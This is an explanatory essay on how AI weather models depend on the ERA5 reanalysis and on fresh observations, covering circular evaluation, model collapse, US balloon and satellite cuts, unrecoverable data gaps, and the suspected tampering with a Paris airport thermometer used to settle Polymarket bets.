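The training material is mostly ERA5, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) that gives hourly estimates of the global atmosphere from 1940 onwards. It draws on more than ten million observations a day. ERA5 is convenient for training neural networks because every variable has a value at every grid point.

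ECMWF's own AI model, the AIFS, became operational on 25 February 2025. According to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), it outperforms the centre's physics-based model for the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes two stages of training. First the model receives past states of the atmosphere and learns to predict the state six hours later. Then it makes up to twelve of these predictions in a row, using its own output as input for the next, so that it learns to cope with its own errors over 72 hours. Training still compares these predictions with a record that contains real observations, so the second stage is not a closed loop.

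A live forecast also needs a starting state, and ERA5 is published too late to supply one. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the delay as about five days for the preliminary version and two to three months for the final one. Weather services therefore start the models from other analyses, whose averages and patterns of error differ from those in the training data. Developers can train a model further on the analyses it will start from in use. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) does this, and reports that it makes the model's skill depend on that source of starting conditions.

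Seo and colleagues ran four AI weather models from 24 start dates in 2023. Forecasts that started from the US Global Forecast System's analysis generally had larger errors than those that started from ERA5. Seo and colleagues warn against concluding from this that ERA5 describes the atmosphere better. The models had learned mainly from ERA5, and the scores also treated ERA5 as the truth, so forecasts that started from it would look good whether or not it was accurate.

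Their remedy uses observations and leaves the forecast model unchanged. A program makes small changes to the starting state until the model's short forecast better matches what instruments recorded. In one experiment, they kept the model and the original starting state fixed and raised or lowered the input temperatures at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau by up to 5 K. The estimated temperatures moved in the same direction and roughly in proportion, including at nearby points with no input, while the typical difference outside the region stayed below about 0.08 K. Those inputs were artificial, but any agency could run a similar test to check whether its observations still influence its estimates.

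Meteorologists are aware of the dependence. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 of them in the United States, and in ten interviews the ERA5 reanalysis came up almost as soon as the conversation turned to AI models. One meteorologist described training on ERA5 as "a model training a model". Others were more worried that so many AI models used the same reanalysis, since errors specific to ERA5 could appear in all of them. That would be a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent instruments fail together. It would be harder to detect because the models would agree with each other.

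Martin and Lin chose people who had encountered AI in their work, so the interviews are good evidence of what specialists worry about but don't reliably show how often those problems occur. They also write that, as of 2026, all current AI weather models were trained on ERA5, but ECMWF had already built models from observations alone.

### Checking the forecasts against stations

Researchers often use a reanalysis to grade the forecasts too. *ForcingDAS* (2026) treats ERA5 as the "ground-truth atmospheric state", though it describes its setup as a controlled testbed, not an operational system. *Multimodal Spatiotemporal Atmospheric Data Assimilation with Latent Video Flow-matching* (2026) acknowledges that station readings are closer to the truth at their own sites, but still scores its global maps against ERA5. This is understandable, because stations cover a small part of the globe and ERA5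 covers all of it.

The choice of reference data can change which forecast model scores better. *AIFS* (2024) compares ECMWF's AI model with its physics-based one for temperature at the 100 hPa level, roughly 16 km up, outside the northern tropics. The AI model did worse than the physics-based model when the reference was ECMWF's own analysis, and better when it was weather balloon readings. The analysis comes from a system built around the physics-based model, so using it as the reference seems to have put the AI model at a disadvantage in this case.

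*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) compared forecasts from seven AI weather models with readings from 458 weather stations in India during 2022. The errors were 15 to 45 per cent larger against the stations than against ERA5, and about twice as large for forecasts 15 days ahead. Gupta and colleagues call the usual practice circular because it tests models against the kind of data they were trained on. The one-day forecasts support this criticism. Those from the six models trained wholly or initially on ERA5 matched ERA5 best, while those from Aurora, which was trained on sixteen different model outputs, came closest to ECMWF's operational forecasts.

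Circularity may not explain the whole gap. A value in ERA5 describes a grid box tens of kilometres across, while a station describes one field. Suppose a forecast has a typical error of 1.0 °C for the box, and the station typically differs from the box by 0.8 °C. If the two errors are independent, the forecast's error against the station will be √(1.0² + 0.8²), or about 1.28 °C. That is 28 per cent larger than its error for the box, well inside the range that Gupta and colleagues found, even without circularity. The larger figure is still the relevant one for a farmer next to the station.

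The instruments may also be wrong. The three models that Gupta and colleagues tested on rainfall predicted slightly more rain than India's gauges recorded. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that the gauges under-recorded, since wind, splashing and sparse coverage all reduce the total. This is plausible, but it is also the explanation most favorable to the models, and the researchers left further analysis to others. Under-recording can't explain the models' errors on heavier rain. In the 2024 gauge comparison, they predicted less moderate-to-strong rain than the gauges recorded, so if the gauges missed some of it, the true shortfall was larger.

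### Learning from raw observations

A model could avoid depending on a reanalysis by learning directly from readings. *GraphDOP* (2024) describes ECMWF's first system of this kind, which trains only on past observations and learns to predict later ones. Morzfeld and Hodyss report that the latest version uses the previous two days of readings. In conference slides, ECMWF (2025) ruled out using forecast fields or physical equations at any stage, including quality control. Quality control matters here because if a centre rejects readings that disagree with a physics model, its choice of data depends on that model.

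ECMWF scientists have since used AIFS-DOP, a version of the AIFS trained on observations, to reconstruct the atmosphere from 1981 to 2022. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* reports that reconstructing the 42 years took one working day, at a resolution of about 112 km. The reconstruction reproduced jet streams, storm tracks and El Niño, and its upper-level wind errors, judged against independent observations, were close to ERA5's. But its hurricanes were too weak and its dry regions too humid.

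ERA5 and the machine-learning system rely on very different assumptions but produced much the same large-scale weather from overlapping observations, so ERA5's large-scale results probably don't come from quirks of its physics model. The comparison can't rule out faults in instruments that both systems used. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* presents the method as a possible complement to future reanalyses, and ECMWF still regards ERA5 and its planned successor ERA6 as the trusted base.

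The word "raw" needs qualification because much of the data comes from satellites. Four of Martin and Lin's interviewees called such indirect observations "basically models". A satellite sensor does make a new physical measurement, but it measures radiation from a deep layer of air. Converting that radiation into a temperature at one height requires a model. For some cloudy scenes, this conversion is so difficult that ECMWF could not use the data in its physics-based forecasts. A system that predicts future radiation from past radiation can skip the conversion during training, but a user who wants a temperature still needs it.

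Other developers train on both reanalysis and direct measurements. In *FuXiWeather2*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train their model on ERA5 and on readings from stations and balloons, so that the readings can correct errors in the reanalysis. They call the balloon readings "anchor measurements". For three kinds of satellite instrument, they had no suitable data from before June 2023 and used simulated observations for that period. Once trained, the system uses only real observations. They report that its analyses are more accurate than ERA5 near the ground.

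Google's WeatherNext 3, already in operational use, shows both the value and the limits of station readings. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) still start its forecasts from ECMWF data and train it partly on ERA5, but they add hourly satellite images and train it to predict temperatures at weather stations. They kept 5 per cent of the land stations out of training. At airport stations in that group, its error score for short-range temperature forecasts was up to 30 per cent lower than WeatherNext 2's and up to 40 per cent lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based system.

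The model developed strong biases in regions with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. To reduce them, Rasp and colleagues added 2,000 "pseudo-stations" at random locations for each hour of data and filled them with values from ERA5 or ECMWF's forecasts. Where thermometers are scarce, the model therefore learns from another model's output. The biases shrank greatly, and the scores at the excluded stations didn't suffer. But those stations belong to the same networks as the rest, which are densest in Europe and North America, so their scores are weak evidence of the model's accuracy in the mountains.

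All these systems still need fresh readings for each forecast. ECMWF has begun to compare how much its physics-based and AI forecasts worsen when it withholds some of those readings (*A comparison of observing system experiments with the physics based IFS*, 2026).

### Predicting emissions instead of measuring them

A factory can go further than a weather service and stop measuring the quantity it has to report. It can instead use a soft sensor, a model that estimates the quantity from other readings. A gas turbine, for instance, emits nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. An analyser in the exhaust stack can measure them continuously, but it needs calibration gas and regular attention from a technician. The plant already records fuel flow, power output and the temperature of the incoming air, and a model can learn how emissions depend on these.

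US rules let some plants report a model's emission figures in place of measurements. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calls such a model a predictive emission monitoring system, and since 2009 its Performance Specification 16 has set out how to test one. The owner must state the range of operating conditions over which the model applies. To use the model to show continuous compliance with an emission limit, the owner must first have testers compare it with a reference method in at least 27 runs, nine each at low, normal and high output. Testers then repeat a shorter version every year, with briefer checks in between, normally once a quarter at first.

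These tests check the soft sensor against the actual exhaust gas. Between tests, it receives new measurements of the fuel flow and the air but none of the exhaust. Suppose that wear in a burner raises emissions from 40 to 60 parts per million while the fuel flow, power and air temperature stay the same. A working analyser would show 60 within minutes, but the model would still show 40 because its inputs have not changed. If such faults begin at random times and the next test always catches them, a plant will under-report for an average of six weeks with quarterly checks, or six months with only an annual test.

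A soft sensor keeps working while an analyser is out of service, and a large disagreement between the two can reveal a fault in either. A regulator could also use a sample of measured hours to correct the soft sensor's annual total. All three uses require somebody to keep an analyser.

### Refitting a model to its own output

A small calculation shows what to expect if the tests stop and each new version of a model learns only from the previous version's output.

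Take an archive of winter-night temperatures that follows a bell curve with variance σ². A program draws *n* temperatures from it, calculates their mean and variance, and keeps only those two numbers. The next program draws *n* values from the fitted curve and does the same. In any sample, the values lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one, so the average squared distance from the sample mean comes out too small. The expected shortfall is a factor of (1 − 1/*n*). After *t* rounds the expected variance is

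σ² × (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With *n* = 100, each round removes only 1 per cent of the remaining variance, which would be hard to notice, but after 100 rounds about 37 per cent of the original variance is left.

The distortion is greatest for extreme values. The last model's standard deviation is only about 60 per cent of the true value. In the original archive, roughly one night in 740 is more than three standard deviations colder than average. If the mean is unchanged, the chance of such a night in the last model is about one in three million. A road authority that planned its salt supply from that model would be unprepared for the coldest nights.

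The mean also shifts slightly at random in each round, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from the true mean. Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, the textbook correction, removes the bias in a single variance estimate but doesn't help much here. The variance averaged over many separate chains of models then stays at σ², but only because a few chains end up with very large values. In a typical chain, about 36 per cent of the original variance is left after 100 rounds.

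Fresh measurements change the outcome. Let a share α of each round's data be new readings from the real distribution, while the rest comes from the previous model with variance *v*. Ignoring drift in the mean, the next variance is

(1 − 1/*n*) × [ασ² + (1 − α)*v*]

The process settles where this equals *v*, which gives

*v*/σ² = (1 − 1/*n*)α / [1 − (1 − 1/*n*)(1 − α)]

When each round has 100 values and 10 per cent of them are real readings (*n* = 100, α = 0.1), the variance settles at about 91 per cent of its true value. With only one real reading per round, it settles at about 50 per cent. A round of 1,000 values with 1 per cent real data does as well as a round of 100 with 10 per cent. Both contain ten real readings, and in this example the number of real readings matters far more than their share.

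### Experiments on model collapse

Larger models behave similarly. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that generative models deteriorated when each learned from its predecessor's output, a result known as model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) summarises the finding as a gradual loss of information about the real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes the limiting case for a bell curve, in which the variance goes to zero and the model produces the same value every time.

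These results depend on throwing old data away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that models tend towards collapse when each generation's output replaces the real data. It found no collapse when the original data stayed in the training set and each generation's output was added to it. This held across a range of model sizes and designs, including models that generate images and the shapes of molecules.

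The winter-night example shows why. If every program fits its curve to the whole pile, with 100 real values at the bottom and 100 synthetic ones added each time, the expected loss in round *k* is 1/(*nk*²) instead of 1/*n*. The losses shrink so quickly that their combined effect has a limit:

(1 − 1/*n*)(1 − 1/4*n*)(1 − 1/9*n*)… = sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

For *n* = 100 this is about 98 per cent, however many rounds follow.

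Later work disputes how widely this reassurance applies. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites one result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and another suggesting that accumulating data only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable for models trained on synthetic data alone, but reports several studies in which accumulating real data mitigates it, and one finding that the proportion of real data has to stay high enough. Some of the disagreement may be over what "collapse" means, since a variance that settles at 91 per cent never recovers the missing 9 per cent but has not gone to zero.

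*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) examines how much data a developer would need to prevent the decline. For the bell curve with no real data after the first round, the variance settles above zero only if the samples grow faster than linearly. If they grow by the same amount each time, with 100 values in the first round, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and so on, the expected variance is still about 95 per cent of the original after 100 rounds, but it eventually falls to zero.

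AI weather forecasting is not an example of model collapse, because training on ERA5 is a single pass from a physics-based model to an AI model, and ECMWF keeps adding new observations to ERA5. Nobody has reported a loop, but one could form if a future reanalysis used an AI model trained on ERA5 to fill the gaps between instruments, and the next AI model trained on that reanalysis. The effect would be strongest where *K* is close to zero.

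Accumulating data also doesn't let a model track a changing world. If the archived nights average −2.0 °C and the climate then warms by 1.5 °C, the old readings and model output will still average about −2.0 °C, however much has accumulated. With 10 per cent fresh readings in each round and no accumulation, the model closes a tenth of the remaining gap between its average and the new one each time. After 22 rounds it is within about 0.15 °C of the new average.

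## When measurements stop being taken

A model can track a changing climate only if it keeps receiving new readings. In March 2025 the US National Weather Service began taking fewer of them. Over the next twenty months the US government also introduced AI forecast models, scaled back its plans for weather satellites and ordered forecasters to resume the balloon launches they had dropped.

### Balloons, AI models and satellites

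A weather balloon carries a small instrument package to about 35 km and radios back temperature, humidity and pressure on the way up. The balloon's drift shows wind speed and direction. The US National Weather Service normally launches one every twelve hours from each of more than 100 sites. CBS News' *National Weather Service scaling back balloon launches due to cuts* lists eleven sites with reduced schedules. Six went down to one launch a day, two launched intermittently, and Omaha, Rapid City and Kotzebue in Alaska stopped altogether. These cuts removed at least 12 of some 200 daily launches, or about 6 per cent. The losses were also clustered, with five of the eleven sites in the neighbouring states of South Dakota, Nebraska and Wyoming.

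The Weather Service blamed a staff shortage. CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* reports that the agency lost about 15 per cent of its workforce to job cuts and buyouts. When the launches stopped, a spokesperson told CBS News that more data make forecasts more accurate, but would not speculate about how much the cuts would matter.

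The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Weather Service's parent agency, introduced a set of global AI forecast models in December 2025. The balloon cuts had come nine months earlier, and the agency gave a reason for them other than a switch to AI. In a Guardian story that Mother Jones republished before the 2026 hurricane season, the Weather Service's Erica Grow Cei said the AI models were an addition to the agency's other models, not a replacement. She said NOAA had built them on data from its physics-based Global Forecast System. Like most AI weather models, they start from an analysis, so they still depend on balloons indirectly.

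Monica Medina, a former senior NOAA official, told the Guardian that the agency needs AI to make sense of more data but is collecting less. Cei replied that talk of missing data was misinformation, and that satellites, balloons, buoys and land sensors supply "a wealth of weather data" every day. Both can be right, because a dozen lost balloons hardly change a daily total of millions of readings, and no one can tell from that total whether an instrument went up over Rapid City.

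Launches also stopped for reasons that had little to do with staffing. Arizona Daily Star's *Global helium crisis sucks air out of Tucson weather balloon flights* found no launches in Tucson after 25 January 2026. A meteorologist in the local office blamed a worldwide helium shortage, while Cei said a supplier couldn't safely reach the rooftop launch site. The war with Iran, which the newspaper also mentions, may have prolonged the stoppage but can't have started it, because it took helium production offline only from March.

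Satellites are the main alternative to balloons, and the government has cut those plans too. NOAA's geostationary satellites stay above the same part of the Earth and send the continuous images that forecasters use to track hurricanes. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that GeoXO, the programme to replace them, has shrunk from six satellites to four and from five instruments to two, which lowers the expected cost from $19.6 billion to $13 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded in October 2026 that it was unclear whether the new satellites would even match the current ones. NOAA accepted the GAO's recommendations, including one to update its plans for gaps in the data.

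Such a gap would occur only if one of NOAA's two working satellites broke down while there was no spare, according to news.at's *US-Wettersatelliten*. NOAA requires a spare, but the present one will probably reach the end of its life in October 2032, some months before the first GeoXO satellite is fully ready. Business Today's *Trump satellite cuts could set US weather forecasting back nearly a decade* makes a gap sound more likely than it is by warning of several months without continuous coverage. The Commerce Department inspector general's *Evaluation of NOAA's Progress Implementing the GeoXO Satellite Program* (March 2026) found adequate progress but also advised NOAA to consider better planning for continuity.

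NOAA's launch plan still includes a lightning mapper, although several reports list it among the cancelled instruments. The first satellite will carry a mapper of the existing generation, and the third may carry a new one if there is money. The plan no longer includes the instruments for hourly air quality and ocean colour. The current geostationary satellites carry neither, so the cuts will prevent two useful new records from starting without ending any existing record.

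In November 2026, CBS News' *National Weather Service ordered to resume twice-daily weather balloon launches* reported an order for offices nationwide to return to their schedule from before the cuts. Lyle's *Twice-Daily Weather Balloon Launches Return Across Montana, Wyoming, Colorado* reports that the sites that had reduced launches have done so, but it appeared on a news aggregator, so launch records would be better evidence.

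### Testing AI systems with missing data

Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) accidentally tested how much missing readings affect an AI system's performance. *HealDA* describes their system, which turns 24 hours of observations into an analysis that a separate forecast model can start from. When they tested it on data from 2022, they noticed gaps of up to a month in the readings from microwave sounders, satellite instruments that sense temperature and humidity at different heights. They suspect that processing errors during the dataset's publication caused the long gaps.

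During the gaps, HealDA's errors rose by about 5 to 10 per cent for most variables. Errors for some variables were more erratic, with large spikes for humidity about 3 km up. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues note that forecast errors roughly double each day. At that rate, a starting error 5 to 10 per cent larger makes a forecast about as inaccurate as one for two to three hours later would normally be (log₂(1.05) to log₂(1.10) of a day).

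*Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a system that learns only from observations and forecasts weather near the ground up to 18 hours ahead. To test the effect of missing readings, the team withheld a random 30 per cent of its US ground stations, then 50 per cent, and kept the satellite, radar and balloon inputs. Forecast errors barely changed with 30 per cent of the stations missing and rose modestly with 50 per cent missing, when they were still lower than those of NOAA's high-resolution physics-based model.

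These results are encouraging for cases such as a power cut or a late data feed. Both systems combine data from many kinds of instrument, and the remaining instruments supplied much of the missing information.

### Why random gaps are easy to survive

Random removal leaves neighbours behind. Imagine 20,000 stations, about as many as ObsCast uses for temperature, scattered at random over the 8 million km² of the contiguous United States. The average distance from any point to the nearest station is

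0.5 / √(20,000 / 8,000,000) = 10 km

Removing a random 30 per cent of the stations increases that distance to about 12 km, and removing half increases it to about 14 km. If instead every station inside a circle 500 km across closes, only about 2.5 per cent of the stations are lost, but a town at the centre is then 250 km from the nearest one. Real stations cluster around towns and airports, so the figures would differ. Balloon sites are typically hundreds of kilometres apart, so closing even one leaves a large gap.

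Along the northern edge of the United States, ObsCast's errors at longer lead times are substantially higher than the physics-based model's, which hints at what losing a region's measurements might do. Zhao and colleagues link these errors to the lack of continuous information about weather entering from Canada, although ObsCast receives some satellite and balloon readings from there. The gap is a limit of ObsCast's design rather than the result of a test that withheld data, but it is consistent with forecasts getting worse where weather arrives from a poorly observed region.

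The effect of an outage also depends on its length. When readings stop, a conventional weather centre can still build on its last forecast. HealDA does not use earlier forecasts, so Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues expect a conventional system to cope better with intermittent outages. But this advantage shrinks as the outage continues. If errors double daily, an uncertainty of 0.5 °C becomes 4 °C after three days, and within about a week the old readings are of little use. A system that copes with losing readings for an afternoon may therefore do much worse after a month without them.

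A permanent loss of measurements eventually affects the training data as well. ObsCast was trained on years of station reports before half of them were withheld, so its training covered how conditions at the missing stations tend to relate to conditions elsewhere. A version trained ten years after those stations closed would have to rely on relationships from before the closures, which might have changed with the climate or land use. Neither experiment tested the effect of training a model after such a loss.

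### Harm that leaves no record

Both experiments had a reference to compare the results with. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues scored HealDA against the ERA5 reanalysis, which presumably still included the sounder readings if the gaps existed only in the published dataset. Zhao and colleagues used ObsCast's own analysis as one of their references, including for the withholding test. When an agency really stops measuring, the reference gets worse along with the forecast.

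The published scores may even improve. Suppose a weather service checks its forecasts at ten balloon sites. The typical error is 1 °C at nine of them and 3 °C at the tenth, a remote site where forecasting is hard, so the average is 1.2 °C. The service then closes the tenth site, and the error there rises to 4 °C, which brings the true average to 1.3 °C. But the service can now check only the other nine, so it reports an average of 1.0 °C.

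The storm that displaced more than 1,000 people in western Alaska in October 2025 shows how hard it is to assign blame afterwards. Weather models had predicted the storm wrongly. The New Republic's *Weather Service Scrambles in Hurricane Season After Trump Purge* cites Rick Thoman, an Alaskan climate specialist who spent three decades at the Weather Service. He points out that more than half of the area's balloon launches scheduled for the days before the storm did not happen, and he finds it "inconceivable" that this had no effect on the forecast.

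Thoman is probably right that the missing balloons had some effect. The stronger claims, that they caused the forecast to fail or that a full set would have given people time to leave, remain in dispute. Models sometimes get storms wrong even when every balloon has flown. Cei's remark about a wealth of data doesn't settle the dispute, because it concerns the whole country and not the air upwind of one storm.

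The usual way to settle such a question is to run the forecast twice, with and without the readings, but nobody can do that here because the readings don't exist. Researchers could instead take earlier Alaskan storms with complete records, withhold the readings from the same sites, and count how often the forecast goes wrong. That would show how much such balloons usually matter, but it couldn't settle the question for October 2025.

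### Uranium, prices and time

Like weather services, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has recently lost readings. Its inspectors use cameras, seals and visits to keep an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are, which they call "continuity of knowledge". Iran cut back this monitoring in 2021 and removed some of the agency's cameras in 2022. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it. After Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors also lost track of Iran's stock of enriched uranium.

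Inspectors who regain access may still be unable to tell what happened during the gap. Suppose they knew of 1,000 centrifuges before it and count 1,200 when they return. The factories may have made 200 in the meantime, or they may have made 600, of which 400 are now somewhere the inspectors haven't looked. An accurate count would be 1,200 either way. Iran's production records could distinguish the two cases, but that evidence would come from the party the inspectors are there to check.

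A government shutdown stopped the US Bureau of Labor Statistics from surveying consumer prices in October 2025. The bureau could not survey October's prices afterwards, and it published no overall index for the month. The Treasury uses that index to adjust the value of its inflation-protected bonds, so it had to substitute a figure from a formula it had set in advance.

This gap was partly recoverable. Once the collectors returned in November, economists could see how much prices had risen since September, though not how much of the rise happened in October. Rents took longer to correct because the Bureau surveys each rented home in its sample only every six months. The homes it missed in October affected the index until April 2026.

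The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps clocks in Boulder, Colorado, that help define official US time. In December 2025 a windstorm cut the power and a backup generator failed. Several clocks kept running on batteries but lost their connection to the system that measures and distributes the time, and the official signal drifted by about five millionths of a second. This is far too small to matter when setting a computer's clock over the internet, where errors of a thousandth of a second are common, but a few scientific and industrial users need more accurate time. NIST detected the error, told its users and corrected it with the help of other clocks.

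### What makes a gap recoverable

It helps if the quantity changes slowly and somebody measures it again. Suppose it wanders at random, with a standard deviation of *s* per day, and an exact reading exists on each side of a gap of *T* days. The uncertainty is greatest in the middle of the gap, where it equals

*s* × √*T* / 2

Suppose a temperature drifts randomly, with independent daily changes that have a standard deviation of *s*. If someone takes accurate readings at the start and end of a gap of *T* days, the uncertainty about the temperature in between is greatest at the midpoint, where it is *s* × √*T* / 2. With *s* = 0.2 °C and a gap of 16 days, that is 0.4 °C. Without the second reading, the uncertainty on day 16 is *s* × √*T*, or 0.8 °C, and it keeps growing. So a new reading also improves the estimate of what happened while nobody was measuring. This method works for a price level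 or the slow drift of a clock, but it works badly for the temperature 5 km above Alaska, which can change by several degrees within hours.

For quantities that change quickly, the best hope of filling a gap is another instrument that was working at the time. NIST could recover because other clocks had kept running and somebody could compare them with Boulder's. Climatologists can estimate some of the missing balloon profiles from satellite and aircraft data, using a reanalysis, but the estimates will be poorest where those data are also sparse. In Iran, satellite images can show activity at a known building, but inspectors can't use them to count the centrifuges at a site they don't know about.

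If a satellite fails before its successor is ready, the agency also cannot run the two side by side. Only a third instrument that overlapped with both could then link their records. A gap of a few months can therefore weaken comparisons across decades.

None of these repairs is possible if nobody knows there was a gap. A database may help its users by filling a missing reading with a model's estimate, provided it marks the value as an estimate. Without the mark, someone in 2040 who studies the Alaskan storm could find a smooth series of temperatures above Kotzebue and never learn that some of the balloons were not launched.

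## When people interfere with sensors

A sensor can also report on schedule but give false readings because someone has interfered with it. This seems to have happened twice in April 2026 to a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport. Its readings were used to settle bets on the weather.

### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket is an online exchange where people bet on events. In one of its daily markets, traders bet on the high temperature in Paris, as measured by the station that the national weather service, Météo-France, runs at the airport. They could buy a share that paid $1 if the high was, for instance, 18 °C, or one that paid $1 if it was anything else.

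On 6 April the afternoon temperature stayed around 18 °C. Early in the evening the reading rose by about 4 °C in 12 minutes and then dropped. *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a second spike on 15 April. The reading reached 18.8 °C in the late afternoon, fell to 16.9 °C, and then climbed to 21.9 °C in 12 minutes. Each spike set the high for the day.

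The time of day made the bets lucrative. By evening the air is normally cooling and most traders consider the day's high settled, so a share in any other result costs almost nothing. According to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), one account bet $119 on 15 April that the high would not be 18 °C and made a profit of $21,398. A profit of 180 times the stake means that a share paying $1 cost about half a cent, so traders were evidently counting the afternoon's 18.8 °C as 18 and considered the result settled. The bet was about twenty times the account's usual size, and the owner later deleted the account.

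Reports differ on the winnings from 6 April. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) gives $14,000, *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (Clubic, 2026) gives $16,500, and Euronews (2026) gives almost €30,000. The figure for 15 April is more certain because NPR found an archived copy of the trader's page. Nobody has shown publicly that whoever placed these bets also went near the thermometer.

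The physical evidence for interference is fairly strong. No other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April, and a warm gust that raised the temperature by 5 °C would probably have reached more than one station. The humidity at the airport also fell sharply at about the same time. That fits local heating, because warming air from 16.9 to 21.9 °C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by roughly a quarter. A loose connection in the thermometer alone would probably not have changed the humidity reading. Météo-France told DL News that its complaint rested on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" as well as on the sensor data, but it has not described those findings. The popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hair dryer comes from online forums.

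Members of Infoclimat, an association of French weather enthusiasts, questioned the first spike the same evening. Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who runs a weather-risk company in Paris, had set his phone to alert him to extreme temperature changes, according to Antena 3's *Anchetă în Franța*, which relays a New York Times report. He was watching that station because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on its readings. Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on the station, and temperature affects how much runway an aircraft needs and whether it needs de-icing. Someone who heats the thermometer to win a bet can therefore also mislead an insurer and an airline.

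The usual quality checks could have caught both spikes. A reading of 22 °C is plausible for Paris in April, but a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes close to or after sunset is not, and a comparison with neighbouring stations would have confirmed the suspicion. People had made that comparison, but the settlement process did not take it into account, and the market paid out anyway. The thermometer's reading alone decided the bets, whatever the forecasts, and the people betting could get to the thermometer.

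Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police, alleging tampering with an automated data-processing system. On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris bets with readings from another airport, Le Bourget. It did not announce the change publicly or reverse the payouts, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026). The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to the national office for combating cybercrime. On 16 July France's gambling regulator, ANJ, ordered internet providers to block Polymarket's site. The regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked" in its notice the next day, *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). Polymarket responded that it was in dialogue with the cybercrime unit. Investigators appear to have announced no arrest, charge or finding, so the tampering is still only suspected.

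### When interference pays

For someone who thinks only about money, interfering with a sensor is worthwhile if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *F*

where *G* is the gain from the changed reading, *C* is the cost of reaching the sensor and altering it, *p* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty, expressed in money.

The cost in Paris seems to have been tiny. Clubic, drawing partly on what Le Monde's reporters saw at the site, describes a barrier one metre high beside a public road, with no camera pointing at the station. Call it $300 for a hair dryer, the journey and the $119 stake. Ta Nea puts the maximum penalty at seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, but courts seldom impose the maximum, so assume that a conviction would cost the offender the equivalent of $100,000. With the $21,398 profit from 15 April, interference pays as long as

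*p* < (21,398 − 300) / 100,000 ≈ 21%

An offender who considered a conviction as bad as losing $500,000, perhaps because prison would end a career, could expect to gain only if the chance of being caught was below about 4 per cent. The decision depends on the offender's own estimate of that chance, and in April 2026 there were reasons to believe it was low. Besides the missing camera, Polymarket had no system for verifying the identity of its French and European users, according to ANJ.

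The formula also helps to compare remedies. After the spikes, somebody fitted a small padlock to the door of the sensor's shelter, which raises *C* by little more than the price of a pair of bolt cutters. A camera would instead raise *p*, the chance of being caught. If *p* rose from 5 to 30 per cent, the expected penalty would go from $5,000 to $30,000 and the bet would no longer be worth fixing. Switching to the Le Bourget station helps only if it is harder to reach or better watched. Aakash Gupta, a market analyst quoted by Clubic, thinks it is neither.

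Contract designers can make interference more expensive without touching the station. A daily high depends on a single moment, so a few minutes of heating are enough. Had the market used the average temperature over 24 hours, 12 minutes at 5 °C too warm would have raised it by

5 × 12 / 1,440 ≈ 0.04 °C

To raise the average by a full degree, someone would have to stand there with the dryer for nearly five hours. The disadvantage of using the average is that most people want to bet on the daily high, and an insurer may need the high too, since a crop can die in one hot afternoon.

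Safeguards that are good enough today may be inadequate when the bets grow. Traders put about $1.4 million into the Paris markets for the two days, or roughly $700,000 a day. If a trader could have won a tenth of one day's total, the gain would have been $70,000, and with a penalty of $100,000 it would have paid to interfere unless the chance of being caught was at least about 70 per cent. Météo-France presumably chose its low fence when the main users were pilots and forecasters, who gain nothing from a false reading. Betting means that some users now could gain from one, but Météo-France didn't set up the market and has to pay for any better fence. There is a case for making the exchange pay, or at least for limiting the size of bets on an exposed instrument.

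A measurement can be hard to fake even when a lot of money depends on it. Jamaica's catastrophe bond paid thousands of times what the Paris bettor made, but to trigger that payout falsely, someone would have had to corrupt the US National Hurricane Center's reports during a storm that many other people were also watching.

The calculation leaves out people who interfere for fun, out of anger or under orders. It also treats the penalty as certain once someone is caught, but a prosecutor still has to link a person at a fence to an anonymous account.

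### Officials who report on themselves

Governments create similar incentives when they judge officials by a measurement the officials can influence. For years, Chinese cities collected their own air-pollution readings and sent them to the central government, which used them to assess the cities' performance. Around 2012, the central government began installing automatic monitors that sent readings straight to a national centre.

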